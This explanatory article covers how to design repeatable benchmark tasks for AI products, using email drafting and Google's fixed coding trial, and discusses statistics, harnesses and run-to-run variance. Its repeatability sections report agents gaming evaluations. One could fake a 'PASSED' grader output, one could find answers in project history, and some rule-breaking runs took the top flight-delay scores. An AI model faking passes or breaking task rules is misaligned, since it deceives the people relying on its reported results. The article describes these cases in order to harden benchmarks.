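# Choosing benchmark tasks for AI products: repeatability, difficulty and the number of tasks

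## What is a benchmark task for an AI product?

In computing, a benchmark is usually a standard task that several systems perform so that people can compare the results. Companies that release AI models publish benchmark scores with them. Benchmarks for the products built on those models, such as writing aids, coding assistants and chat windows, are newer and rarer. They are also harder to make, because much of the result depends on what the user does.

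Suppose the maker of an email program adds a button that drafts replies and wants to know whether it helps. The maker can write one email, have every participant answer it, and record how long they take and how good their answers are. Watching people use the button on their own mail is also useful, but the results are harder to compare because everyone's mail is different and a fast reply may only mean an easy message. The shared email, with its instructions, starting materials and scoring rule, is a *task stimulus*, the fixed piece of work that every participant or product gets.

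A *product benchmark* is a repeatable test of an AI feature as people use it. It covers the interface and the user's reading, prompting and correcting, as well as the text the model produces. A *model benchmark* is a set of tasks that researchers give to an AI model and score without involving a user.

### Why the model's score is not enough

The model behind the draft button will already have benchmark scores, typically from tests such as MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Software sends the model each question, picks out its answer and computes the percentage correct. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists fixed items, stable scoring rules, isolated trials and success criteria set in advance as common features of such tests. These features help other people reproduce the result, but the tests don't measure most of what the email program's maker cares about. In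 *How Do You Measure AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Columbia University computer scientist Lydia Chilton gives the example of a sales email. A model can write one that looks and sounds right, but, she asks, "did that cold email get you the response you wanted?"

An AI product adds software to the model, including hidden instructions, filters and settings that the user never sees. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on identical questions from nine benchmarks, using both the programming interface (API) that developers use and the chat window that the public uses. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average in the chat window, and the order of the systems could change. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8% and GPT 5.3 Instant scored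 91.5% through the API, but in the chat window they scored 90.8% and 93.9% respectively. The companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so some of the gap may come from different models. This hardly matters to someone choosing a product, since they would be using the chat window.

An AI product's results also depend on the person using it. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, took 396 MMLU questions and collected answers from models alone, from people alone, and from people who could chat with a model. GPT-4o alone beat the weaker Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. When people used the two models, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question unaided. Chang and colleagues found two reasons for this. Users introduced ambiguity that the full benchmark question does not have, and they sometimes caught the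 AI's mistakes, of which the weaker model made more. Both models are now old, and answering exam questions differs from drafting emails, but any model will write a poor email about a refund if the user forgets to mention that the refund has gone through.

A team with only model scores may pick the wrong model, or pay for a lead that its users will barely notice. Teams have had few other measures. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a quick search for benchmarks of how programmers experience generative AI, which found 42 papers on AI benchmarks but none on that subject. Some newer work comes closer. *UXBench* (2026) has 7,400 test cases from logs of real conversations with AI assistants, and scores models on predicting users' feedback and on writing responses. But nobody does a task in it,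 so it is a model benchmark with more realistic material. Good practice is unsettled even for model benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran to March 2026.

### The parts of a task stimulus

A usable stimulus has five parts. For the draft button they might look like this:

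| Part | In the email task |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Reply to this customer, using the facts in the note. Send the reply when you would be happy to have your name on it. |
| Starting state | An open message from a customer whose order is late, asking for a new delivery date and a refund of the postage; a note giving the date, approving the refund and forbidding any discount; an empty reply box |
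| Tools allowed | The email program and its spelling checker, plus the draft button for those who are testing it; no other AI |
| Time limit | 15 minutes |
| Scoring rule | Time from opening the message to pressing "send"; one point for each of the three facts handled correctly; a mark from 1 to 5 for tone, from a judge who does not know whether the writer had AI |

Without the note, there would be no right answer to score. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), an experiment on answering email on a phone, used the same device, with nine incoming emails and a short briefing for each. For an invitation to a high school reunion, the briefing mentioned a date on which the participant was unavailable. The researchers kept the briefings from the AI because they contained information only the user would know. Participants had to supply the facts themselves, and the researchers could then check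 every reply for those facts.

For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave staff a fixed task in ordinary office software. They read two reports, wrote a summary of their similarities and differences, and sent the results to senior colleagues in a short Outlook email. Some staff had Microsoft's Copilot assistant and some did not. One researcher timed each person from a recording, and a second marked the emails on a five-point scale without knowing who had used Copilot.

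### Three problems in choosing the task

Paradis and colleagues, who work on programming tools at Google, name three difficulties that any team will face when it tries to evaluate an AI product rigorously. First, the team has to agree on what to measure and build instruments good enough to measure it. Second, it has to decide which tasks to use, how hard they should be, and whether one is enough. Third, the products keep changing while the team does this work.

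"Time saved", the obvious measure for email, can refer to several quantities. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade who kept diaries estimated that Copilot saved them 0.2 hours (12 minutes) per email, while the average saving in the timed task was 13 seconds. The trial evaluation from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives 25 minutes for email writing, a figure that comes from a statistical model and not from timing people on a set email. These figures cannot all describe the same thing, and the Department for Business and Trade warns readers against comparing its findings with those of other departments.

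People can also work faster while producing worse results. *Content-Driven Local Response* found that participants took an average of 3.2 minutes to answer an email by hand and 2.0 minutes with a tool that wrote the whole reply from a short prompt. But 18% of the tool's replies missed a key fact from the briefing, compared with 13% of those written by hand. Omissions were most common when participants gave the AI no input. This happened in 83 replies across the study's two AI designs, and 49% of them missed a key fact. A benchmark that measured only time would have counted many of these replies as successes.

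A benchmark task should be neither too easy nor too hard to show whether the product helps. Suppose a team is testing an AI button for replying to emails. If the email only needs "Thanks, got it", everybody will finish in seconds with or without the button. If it is a legal threat, most people will fail or refuse to send anything. The button can make a visible difference on an email of intermediate difficulty, though perhaps only for that kind of email, so a team that wants to draw conclusions about email in general will need to test more than one.

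Paradis and colleagues observe that a simple prompt was a novelty to users only a year before they wrote, but that the keenest users were now building agents, programs that carry out work on their own. If next year's email program answers routine mail overnight, the user will never open the customer's message, and a scoring rule that starts timing when the user opens it can't be applied.

### Three comparisons

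Judging whether a product is good always means comparing it with something. The Google team wanted its benchmark to show how much AI features were worth to users, how they compared with competitors' features, and whether they were improving. One stimulus may serve all three purposes, but each has its own requirements.

Comparing AI against no AI requires a *control group*, participants whom the researchers randomly assign to do the task without the feature. The task therefore has to be possible without AI in a reasonable time, and the scoring rule has to be fair to replies written that way. A rule that rewards length would favor the AI. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, the whole-reply tool produced emails 77% longer than those people wrote unaided. The team must also keep the control group from using other AI tools, which is harder now that so many people have a chatbot on their phone.

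A comparison between two products doesn't need a control group, but both products must be tested with the same stimulus, and neither should get a task built around its own best feature. The participants' habits matter too, since someone who has used one email program for years will be slow in its rival. A looser method is to compare published figures, as Paradis and colleagues did with Google's estimate and those for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They call the comparison a ballpark one. The best-known Copilot figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which 95 freelance programmers had to write a small web server in JavaScript. Google's participants were its own engineers, working in C++ on a different task, so any difference between the two results combines the effects of the products, the people and the work.

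To compare a new version of a product with the last one, the team has to keep the stimulus intact and record everything around it, because the old version may no longer exist when the new one is ready. While both versions are running, the team can take a shortcut and run an A/B experiment, which gives some live users one version and some the other. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* recommends quick A/B experiments because offline metrics "are often only rough proxies of user value". These experiments have the large advantage of measuring real work, but every user brings different work, and the experiments can't include a rival's product or, usually, last year's version.

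### Reading the result

At the Department for Business and Trade, the three people who used Copilot finished the email in 7 minutes 30 seconds on average, and the two who did not took 7 minutes 43 seconds. The emails written with Copilot scored 4.7 out of 5 for quality, and the others scored 3.5. The department was right to tell readers to treat these numbers with caution, and a few terms from statistics explain why.

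*Random assignment* means that chance, rather than anyone's preference, decides who gets the AI. The department's Copilot users came from a pilot that most participants had volunteered for, and its non-users were colleagues whom pilot participants had named. If keen volunteers already write good emails, Copilot could look more effective than it is. Tossing a coin for each person would leave only accidental differences between the groups, which shrink as the groups grow.

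In a *between-subject* design, each person works under only one condition, with the draft button or without it. In a *within-subject* design, each person does both, so differences in typing speed affect both conditions equally. But someone who has just answered the late-order email by hand will answer it faster the second time with any tool, because they have had practice. *Content-Driven Local Response* avoided this by giving each of its 126 participants nine different emails, three for each of its two AI designs and three to answer by hand, and by rotating the order of the tools and the topics. Even then, one condition can affect behavior in the next. Chang and colleagues worried that people who had already tried a question would use the AI differently, so they also ran a condition in which people went straight to the AI.

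The *standard error* is the amount by which a result would typically miss the true value if someone repeated the study many times with fresh participants. A *confidence interval* uses it to give a range around the result. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, and about 95 in 100 such intervals will contain the true value. In the phone study, the whole-reply tool saved 70 seconds with a standard error of 7.7, which gives an interval from 55 to 85 seconds. The other design, which offered suggestions sentence by sentence, saved an estimated 4 seconds if an optional polishing step is excluded. Its interval ran from 28 seconds faster to 19 seconds slower, so the study doesn't show whether that design saves a little time or adds a little. If the trade department's writers varied as much as the people in the phone study, the standard error on their 13-second gap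 would be about two minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to model benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that when a model answers half of 164 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/164}$, or about 4 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their totals, as in a within-subject study but with questions in place of people. Models also vary from one attempt to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, one model's scores on two evaluations can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

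*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a between-subject test with one email per person, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in average time, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations (the spread of individual times in each group), and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power at the conventional 5% significance level. The spreads in the phone study were 151 seconds by hand and 114 with the whole-reply tool. To detect its 70-second saving, a team would need just under 60 people per group. That agrees with the advice of Paradis and colleagues, who put the requirement for a study like theirs at more than 100 participants. A saving half as large would take about 230 people per group.

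## How did Google build and use one fixed coding task?

The most detailed public account of building a fixed coding task comes from two papers by one team at Google. Paradis and colleagues describe how they chose and piloted the task for testing AI features. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports the results when 96 Google engineers did it. The engineers used AI tools from the middle of 2024, which are now badly out of date, so the speed result is mainly of historical interest, but any test of this kind will involve the same design decisions.

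### Choosing the task

The team wanted a task that engineers could do at their own desks, without a researcher present, in the time they could reasonably set aside, so it set a limit of 2.5 hours. The task also had to be one that most of Google's back-end engineers, who build the parts of a service that users never see, could expect in their daily work. And it had to be complex enough that they would write code, build it (turn it into a program that runs) and test it. This ruled out toy problems and the short puzzles on LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews.

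Paradis and colleagues also wanted the task to draw on the full range of Google's developer tools. This is sensible, since a study can't measure the value of a tool that participants don't need, but it favors tasks in which tools matter. An engineer who spends the day on one-line fixes may save a smaller share of their time than one doing such tasks.

A group of engineers then suggested tasks, using the small JavaScript web server from the GitHub Copilot trial as a guide. They chose a C++ logging service, which receives messages from another product and stores them in a file. C++ is one of the main languages at Google, and logging is common, rather dull work with clear right answers.

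### Piloting it

Paradis and colleagues tried the task on C++ developers whose experience with logging systems varied. Each developer came to a lab, received the instructions and was randomly assigned to work with or without AI for up to 1.5 hours. The lead author watched, took notes and adjusted the instructions during the session. An engineer was on call to answer questions and help change the task.

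Nobody could finish the first version of the task in the time allowed. The team reduced it, brought in more developers and revised it again. Their rule was to stop once three people in a row finished in under 1.5 hours without help from the researcher. That took eight sessions, half with AI and half without. Piloting both conditions is worth copying because the control group also has to be able to finish.

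The rule worked well as a check on the instructions. Participants sent the team few questions during the trial, and most were about scheduling. But three successes are far too few to show how long a task takes. If only 60% of engineers could finish within 90 minutes, three in a row would still do so about one time in five. The average time in the trial was 104 minutes, longer than the 90 minutes allowed in the pilot. A few slow engineers raised that average, and a more typical time was about 86 minutes, so perhaps half of the participants needed more than 90 minutes. This did little harm because the team had set aside 2.5 hours. If the team had relied on the pilot and stopped everyone at 90 minutes, it might have lost half of its finishing times.

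The questionnaires went through a similar process. Nine engineers, and later another eight, read each question aloud, put it in their own words and explained how they arrived at an answer. Several questions failed this test even though other teams had published and used them. Some asked two things at once, and others had confusing answer scales.

### The final task

Participants began with ten existing files containing 474 lines of code. The instructions described a fictional product that sends messages about where its user is walking. Participants had to write a service that would add each message, with the date, to a file until the user began a new walk, and then discard the old messages. Smaller requirements were that each user's messages needed a separate file, spaces in the file's name had to become underscores, and the name of any new file had to include Google's data retention policy.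 These details serve the same purpose as the facts in the late-order email.

The engineer also had to update the files that control how the program is built and tested. The task was complete when all the tests passed. This rule is clear and needs no judge, but passing depended partly on files the participants controlled. They could edit the tests, since a test might refer to a function by a name they had not used. A team reusing the design could keep a second set of tests that participants never see.

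Passing a test also doesn't show that the code is good. Paradis and colleagues did not study quality, so a tidy solution and a barely readable one counted equally if they took the same time to write. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a later trial of how easy AI-assisted code is to maintain, used a task that was larger and expected to take longer.

Google published the instructions, with placeholders for the names of its internal systems. Outsiders can copy the design but can't run exactly the same test, because the starting files are part of Google's private code collection and the finished service has to run on its private infrastructure.

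### The trial

In June and July 2024, a separate team recruited engineers by email. They had to have been at Google for at least a year, be proficient in C++, have some experience with logging and use Cider V, the company's version of a popular code editor. Everyone filled in a questionnaire and spent up to half an hour learning the AI features. The researchers then assigned 48 people to work with AI and 48 to work without it. Because the training came first, both groups had the same preparation, and the AI group did not have to learn the features during the timed task. The training also served as compensation, because Google's rules limited what the team could give participants.

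The AI group had three features, all of which were already in everyday use at Google:

- Code completion suggested the next line or lines as the engineer typed.
- Smart Paste adjusted copied code to fit its new surroundings.
- "Natural Language to Code" let the engineer select some code, type a request such as "implement also for days" and accept or reject the result.

The control group turned these features off in the editor's settings but otherwise had identical instructions. The design was between-subject, so each engineer did the task once.

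The researchers took the times from software logs, which covered the editor and related tools such as code search. Timing started when an engineer created the workspace for the study and stopped at the last recorded action in the editor. Paradis and colleagues warn that a study like this is unlikely to be rigorous if it relies on participants' own estimates of their time.

Of the 96 engineers, 93 finished. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114. Individual times ranged from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes, which is a huge spread for people at one company doing one task. The standard errors of the two averages were 9.3 and 8.1 minutes, so the 18-minute gap has a standard error of about 12. Its 95% interval runs from 42 minutes saved to 6 minutes lost. (The paper also gives 60.3 minutes as the standard error of the overall average. That must be the standard deviation, since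 the standard error would be about 6.)

### What "21% faster" means

Paradis and colleagues based the trial's main estimate on the natural logarithm of each time rather than on these averages. Taking logarithms is a common choice for data in which most values are moderate and a few are very large. On a log scale, going from 120 minutes to 60 counts the same as going from 60 to 30, because both halve the time. The team then fitted a regression to the log times, a statistical model that estimates the effect of AI while holding other factors constant. In the best-fitting version, those factors were the engineer's seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI tools.

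The coefficient for AI was −0.24. To turn it back into a percentage, one calculates

$$1 - e^{-0.24} \approx 0.21$$

which means 21% less time. The 95% interval for the coefficient ran from −0.51 to 0.03, or from about 40% less time to 3% more. The *p*-value was 0.086. That is, if AI made no difference at all, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 9 of every 100 such trials. The usual limit for calling a result statistically significant is 5.

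A simpler comparison of log times, without the other factors, gave a *p*-value of 0.038, which is within the limit. The paper's statement that AI "significantly shortened" the task depends on this comparison. The result weakened when the other factors were included because chance had put more heavy coders in the AI group. In that group 44% of engineers said they coded for five or more hours a day, against 28% of the control group. People who coded that much took 32% less time in general, an advantage of 0.38 on the log scale. Multiplying 0.38 by the 16-point difference between the groups gives 0.06, which is also the gap between the adjusted estimate and the estimate of −0.30 (26% less time) that ignores coding hours. Imbalances of this size are normal with 48 people per group. On the adjusted estimate, which is the better one, the tools probably saved time, but the amount is very uncertain.

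The phrase "21% faster" can mislead, because a person who needs 21% less time gets through about 27% more work per hour. Paradis and colleagues say that their result aligns with a pooled analysis of three field experiments, in which developers with GitHub Copilot submitted 26% more pieces of code. But that figure is a rate of output, and theirs is a saving in time. Converted to a rate of output, Google's result is about 27%. The close match with 26% is mostly luck, because Google's interval is so wide.

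The printed results also contain a mistake. The text gives the average log time as 4.6 with AI and 4.3 without, which would mean about 99 minutes with AI and 74 without. But the averages in minutes and every version of the regression show the AI group as faster, which is also what the paper concludes, so the two labels were almost certainly swapped. Anyone collecting results from several trials should use the regression coefficient, because the printed log averages would make Google's AI appear to slow people down.

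The 4.4-minute time is also odd. It is hard to believe that anyone read the instructions, wrote the service and got the tests to pass that quickly, and the figure may belong to one of the three engineers who did not finish. On a log scale, it lies more than four standard deviations below the mean and accounts for about a fifth of all the variation in the data, though it would hardly affect an average of minutes. Leaving this person out would move the gap between the groups by about 0.06, a quarter of the estimated effect, in a direction that depends on which group they were in. A team should decide before its trial how to handle unfinished attempts and implausibly short ones.

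The paper is less convincing on who benefits most. Paradis and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI helps people who code for many hours a day more than it helps others. The estimate for this extra benefit was −0.29, with a standard error of 0.29, so it could easily be zero. They make a similar suggestion about senior engineers, but the *p*-value was 0.706. They acknowledge that such questions need larger samples. The standard error for the extra benefit was about twice the one for AI's overall effect, so estimating both equally precisely would take about four times as many people.

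### How many engineers would have been enough?

The previous section gave a formula for the number of people a trial needs. If the spread is the same in both groups, it becomes

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

with $d$ again the difference to detect and $s$ the shared standard deviation. The 15.7 is twice the earlier constant and comes from the general version in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations. It is $2 \times (1.960 + 0.842)^2$, where 1.960 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power.

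The standard deviation of log time in Google's trial was 0.69. To detect the effect the trial estimated, a team would need $15.7 \times 0.69^2 / 0.24^2$, or about 130 engineers per group. To detect a 10% reduction, it would need about 670 per group, because $d$ would be only 0.105 (the natural logarithm of 0.9, ignoring the minus sign).

| Reduction in time | Difference in log time | Engineers per group |
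|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.40 | 47 |
| 21% | 0.24 | 130 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 670 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 2,840 |

The required sample size grows quickly because the formula squares the difference. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample.

With 48 people per group, Google's trial had an 80% chance of detecting a time saving of about a third, but only about a 40% chance of detecting a saving of 21%. Paradis and colleagues describe the study as adequately powered for its main question, which would have been true if Google's tools had matched the 56% saving reported for GitHub Copilot. By the formula, detecting a saving that large takes only about a dozen engineers per group. A team that plans its trial around the most impressive published result will probably recruit too few people.

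Adjusting for experience and coding hours would cut the required sample size by roughly a tenth, because the best regression explained less than a tenth of the variation in log time. Leaving out the 4.4-minute attempt would lower the standard deviation to about 0.62 and the required sample size from 130 to about 105. The remaining variation comes from differences between engineers that the questionnaire did not capture and from each engineer's circumstances that day.

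These figures matter most for the comparisons that product teams usually want. Showing that one helpful coding assistant gets work done in 10% less time than another would take about 1,340 engineers. At up to four hours each, that could take over 5,000 hours, or more than two and a half years of work for one person. Tracking progress is nearly as hard. If last year's version saved 21% of the time and this year's saves 30%, the new version takes 11% less time than the old one, and a trial would need about 510 people per group to detect the difference. Google's design can show that an AI product helps a lot, but almost no team has the budget to rank two good products, or two versions of one, using a single long task in this way.

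### What it cost, and when to copy it

The project took almost a year. Paradis and colleagues advise recruiting more than 100 participants, which is optimistic for a coding task with this much variation. From the trial, Google's leadership got an estimate of what the AI features were worth, and the product team got engineers' opinions of each feature. The AI group had all three features switched on, so the trial can't show how much of the time saved came from any one of them, such as Smart Paste.

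The paper does not recommend this approach for everyone. For simple tasks, it suggests something closer to ordinary usability testing, in which researchers watch people use a product for its main jobs. It encourages makers of coding tools to reuse the task and questionnaires with small changes, which saves much of the preparation. A team with a complex product for non-technical users may have to repeat parts of the process. The paper advises such a team to ask first whether the project is a high enough priority and how much statistical significance matters to the team.

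Some steps in the year's work were quick enough to suit a much smaller project. The maker of the email program could write down its criteria, test its questions on a few colleagues and pilot its late-order email task with eight people. At 15 minutes each, the pilot would take two hours of participants' time. The trial would also take less time than Google's because the task is much shorter.

### Has Google run the task again?

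Paradis and colleagues wrote that their first estimate would let Google aim for systematic improvements over time. Keeping the task fixed makes it possible to compare later results with that estimate, but Google does not appear to have published a second run. The recent papers on Google Research's *Software engineering* page cover other subjects, such as how AI agents should behave and how to judge the bug fixes they write. For one of them, researchers interviewed 12 Google developers who write standing instructions for coding agents, and all 12 relied on informal "vibe checks" to tell whether the instructions worked.

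The tools have changed since the trial, when none of the three features could carry out a whole job alone. Google says in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that AI now generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve, up from 50% the previous fall, and that its engineers are starting to direct groups of autonomous agents. The 21% figure doesn't show how much time such tools save, and an agent might finish the logging service with little human work left to time.

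Google's researchers have also become more interested in other methods. Ciera Jaspan, who leads the engineers in Google's developer intelligence group, discussed the change in *AI and productivity* (2025), a podcast episode from the developer productivity company DX. Jaspan said laboratory studies were appropriate while the technology was new, but researchers are now starting to study developers working on their own problems in their own code. These studies are more realistic, but they lack the fixed task that would have allowed a direct comparison with 2024.

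## What must stay the same for a task to be repeatable?

A test is repeatable when running it again under the same conditions gives the same result within a known margin. If Google gave its logging task to another 96 engineers now, it would get a different result. Part of the change would come from newer tools, which is what the company would care about. The rest could come from differences in the instructions, the engineers or their computers, or from chance. A team therefore has to fix what it can and then measure how much the result still varies.

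### The task and its scoring

A task's wording is the easiest thing to change by accident. For *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark of everyday requests about shopping, food, gaming and DIY, experts began with very simple prompts. Models routinely left out things the experts expected, such as a price or a link to the product, so the makers added a short text to each prompt spelling out what users wanted. This made the grading fairer but also created a new test. Even established tests can exist in several versions. The Decoder reports that popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, use different prompts and settings, and that one model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The remedy is to keep the instructions in a file with a version number and treat any edit as a new version.

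Every run also needs a fresh copy of the starting files. If the last participant's reply to a customer is still in the mailbox, the next participant faces a different task. The files should not contain the answer either. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) overhauled a public set of 731 programming tasks taken from real software projects. They had to remove each project's change history from the files because an agent could find the original programmers' fix there.

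A list of allowed tools is of little use unless software enforces it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, with written rules about which data they could use. Only ten of 312 runs broke the rules, but those ten included the seven highest scores. A time limit in minutes suits people, but how much an agent can do in that time depends partly on how busy the model's server is. The study instead allowed each run 40 experiments and a fixed amount of processor time, and did not count the time the model spent writing.

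Scoring can cause many problems. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. In 247 of them, the main fault was in the grading software or the computer setup, and in 141 the tests checked for something the instructions didn't mention. The old grading program ran on the machine the agent had just used, so an agent could replace that machine's copy of Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without solving the task. The new version copies the agent's changes to a clean machine and grades them there.

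Simpler scorers also make mistakes. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) counted the brands that chatbots recommend. Its original software searched for strings of lower-case letters anywhere in the text and found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, presumably because "they" and "money" contain "ey". The corrected count was 437.

Participants are harder to keep the same than files. Random assignment doesn't make this year's participants resemble last year's. Paradis and colleagues wrote a questionnaire that records job title, years of programming, main languages and experience with AI, so a later team could at least see how its engineers differed from the first 96.

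### The harness and the computer

In an AI agent, the harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools, returns the tools' results to it and trims the conversation when it gets too long. A product benchmark treats the harness as part of the product. However, the harness makes it harder to compare models, and a vendor's update to it halfway through a study can change the results.

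In published comparisons, changing the harness can appear to have a large effect on a model's score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. But most such comparisons use only one run of each combination of model and harness, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

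In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests. They added the missing check by rerunning the same combination of model and harness with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. Averaged over the models, no harness beat another by more than chance would explain.

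Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects. OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it beat one of them by 14 points on the hard tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside programming, in 156 cases about banking conduct rules. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewing step and 82.1% in one where it had to search for the bank's policy. For another model, the choice among five harnesses made no detectable difference. So a team can't correct for a new harness by adding or subtracting a standard number of points, and has to keep the old one or test again.

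If an agent runs programs, the computing resources available to it must also stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks agents carry out by typing commands. The runs used six levels of resources, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit. Scores were 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and chance could explain any rise in the score. Beyond that, the agent could use methods that would otherwise have run out of memory, such as installing large packages, which in effect made the test easier.

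The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where programs need less memory. Scores rose by 1.54 points with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic advises setting both a guaranteed amount and a higher cut-off, close enough together that scores at the two levels don't differ detectably.

### Why does the same prompt give different answers?

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

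Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a model give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

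A model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which a model's server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is processing together, which varies with other people's traffic. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer can then change too, because each token depends on the ones before it.

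Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order never changes, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate test job. Only people who run the model themselves can use this fix, and they must also keep the same hardware, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics chips can change a model's answers too.

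Temperature 0 may also change what a team is trying to measure. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested the coding model DeepSWE-preview at two temperatures in the same harness. It solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, and its score varied just as much from run to run at temperature 0. A product test should use the same temperature as the product and accept the randomness.

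### How much do runs differ?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve setups, combining three models, two harnesses and two temperatures, ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, and someone who ran the test only once could have reported either. These models are weak by current standards, but newer ones also vary. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build and revise web applications, the grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025 between runs, while the two models differed by only 0.001.

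A benchmark's overall score can stay steady even when results on individual tasks change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent on the same benchmark five times, and the agent's overall score stayed within a point or two of 67 out of 100. Yet of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. A team that had used one of those 16 as its only task would have got a pass or a fail more or less by luck.

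The flight-delay study most closely matches the situation of a team with a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the same task. They scored each run by how often the finished program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. Two runs of the same pairing typically differed by more than the pairings' averages did. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

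The arithmetic is easy to do for a task with a simple pass or fail. Suppose the maker of the email program runs the draft button 20 times on the late-order email, and 12 drafts get all three facts right. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% range for the true pass rate:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

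Here $p$ is the observed pass rate of 0.6, $n$ is the 20 runs, and $z$ is 1.96. The range is 39% to 78%. If the true rate is 60%, about a quarter of pairs of 20-run tests will differ by four passes or more. An unchanged product could pass 14 runs in March and 10 in April, so its pass rate would appear to drop from 70% to 50%.

| Result | 95% interval for the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
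| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% |

Runs of software are cheap compared with engineers, so a few hundred is often feasible. But they only give a precise measure of performance on that one email, and a battery's budget has to be divided between tasks and runs. Public benchmarks have started to require some repetition. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five attempts at every task.

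### Choosing the number of runs

Żatuchin's protocol offers a way to choose the number instead of guessing. It is for auditors who ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly and count the brands it names. The auditor starts with a pilot of about ten runs per question and calculates two variances (squared standard deviations). One, $\sigma_b^2$, describes how much the questions' true averages differ from each other. The other, $\sigma_w^2$, describes how much repeated answers to one question differ. With $n$ runs per question, the reliability of the averages is

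$$G = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/n}$$

This is the share of the variation in the averages that is not noise. To reach the usual target of 0.8, the noise term must shrink to a quarter of $\sigma_b^2$, which gives $n = 4\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$.

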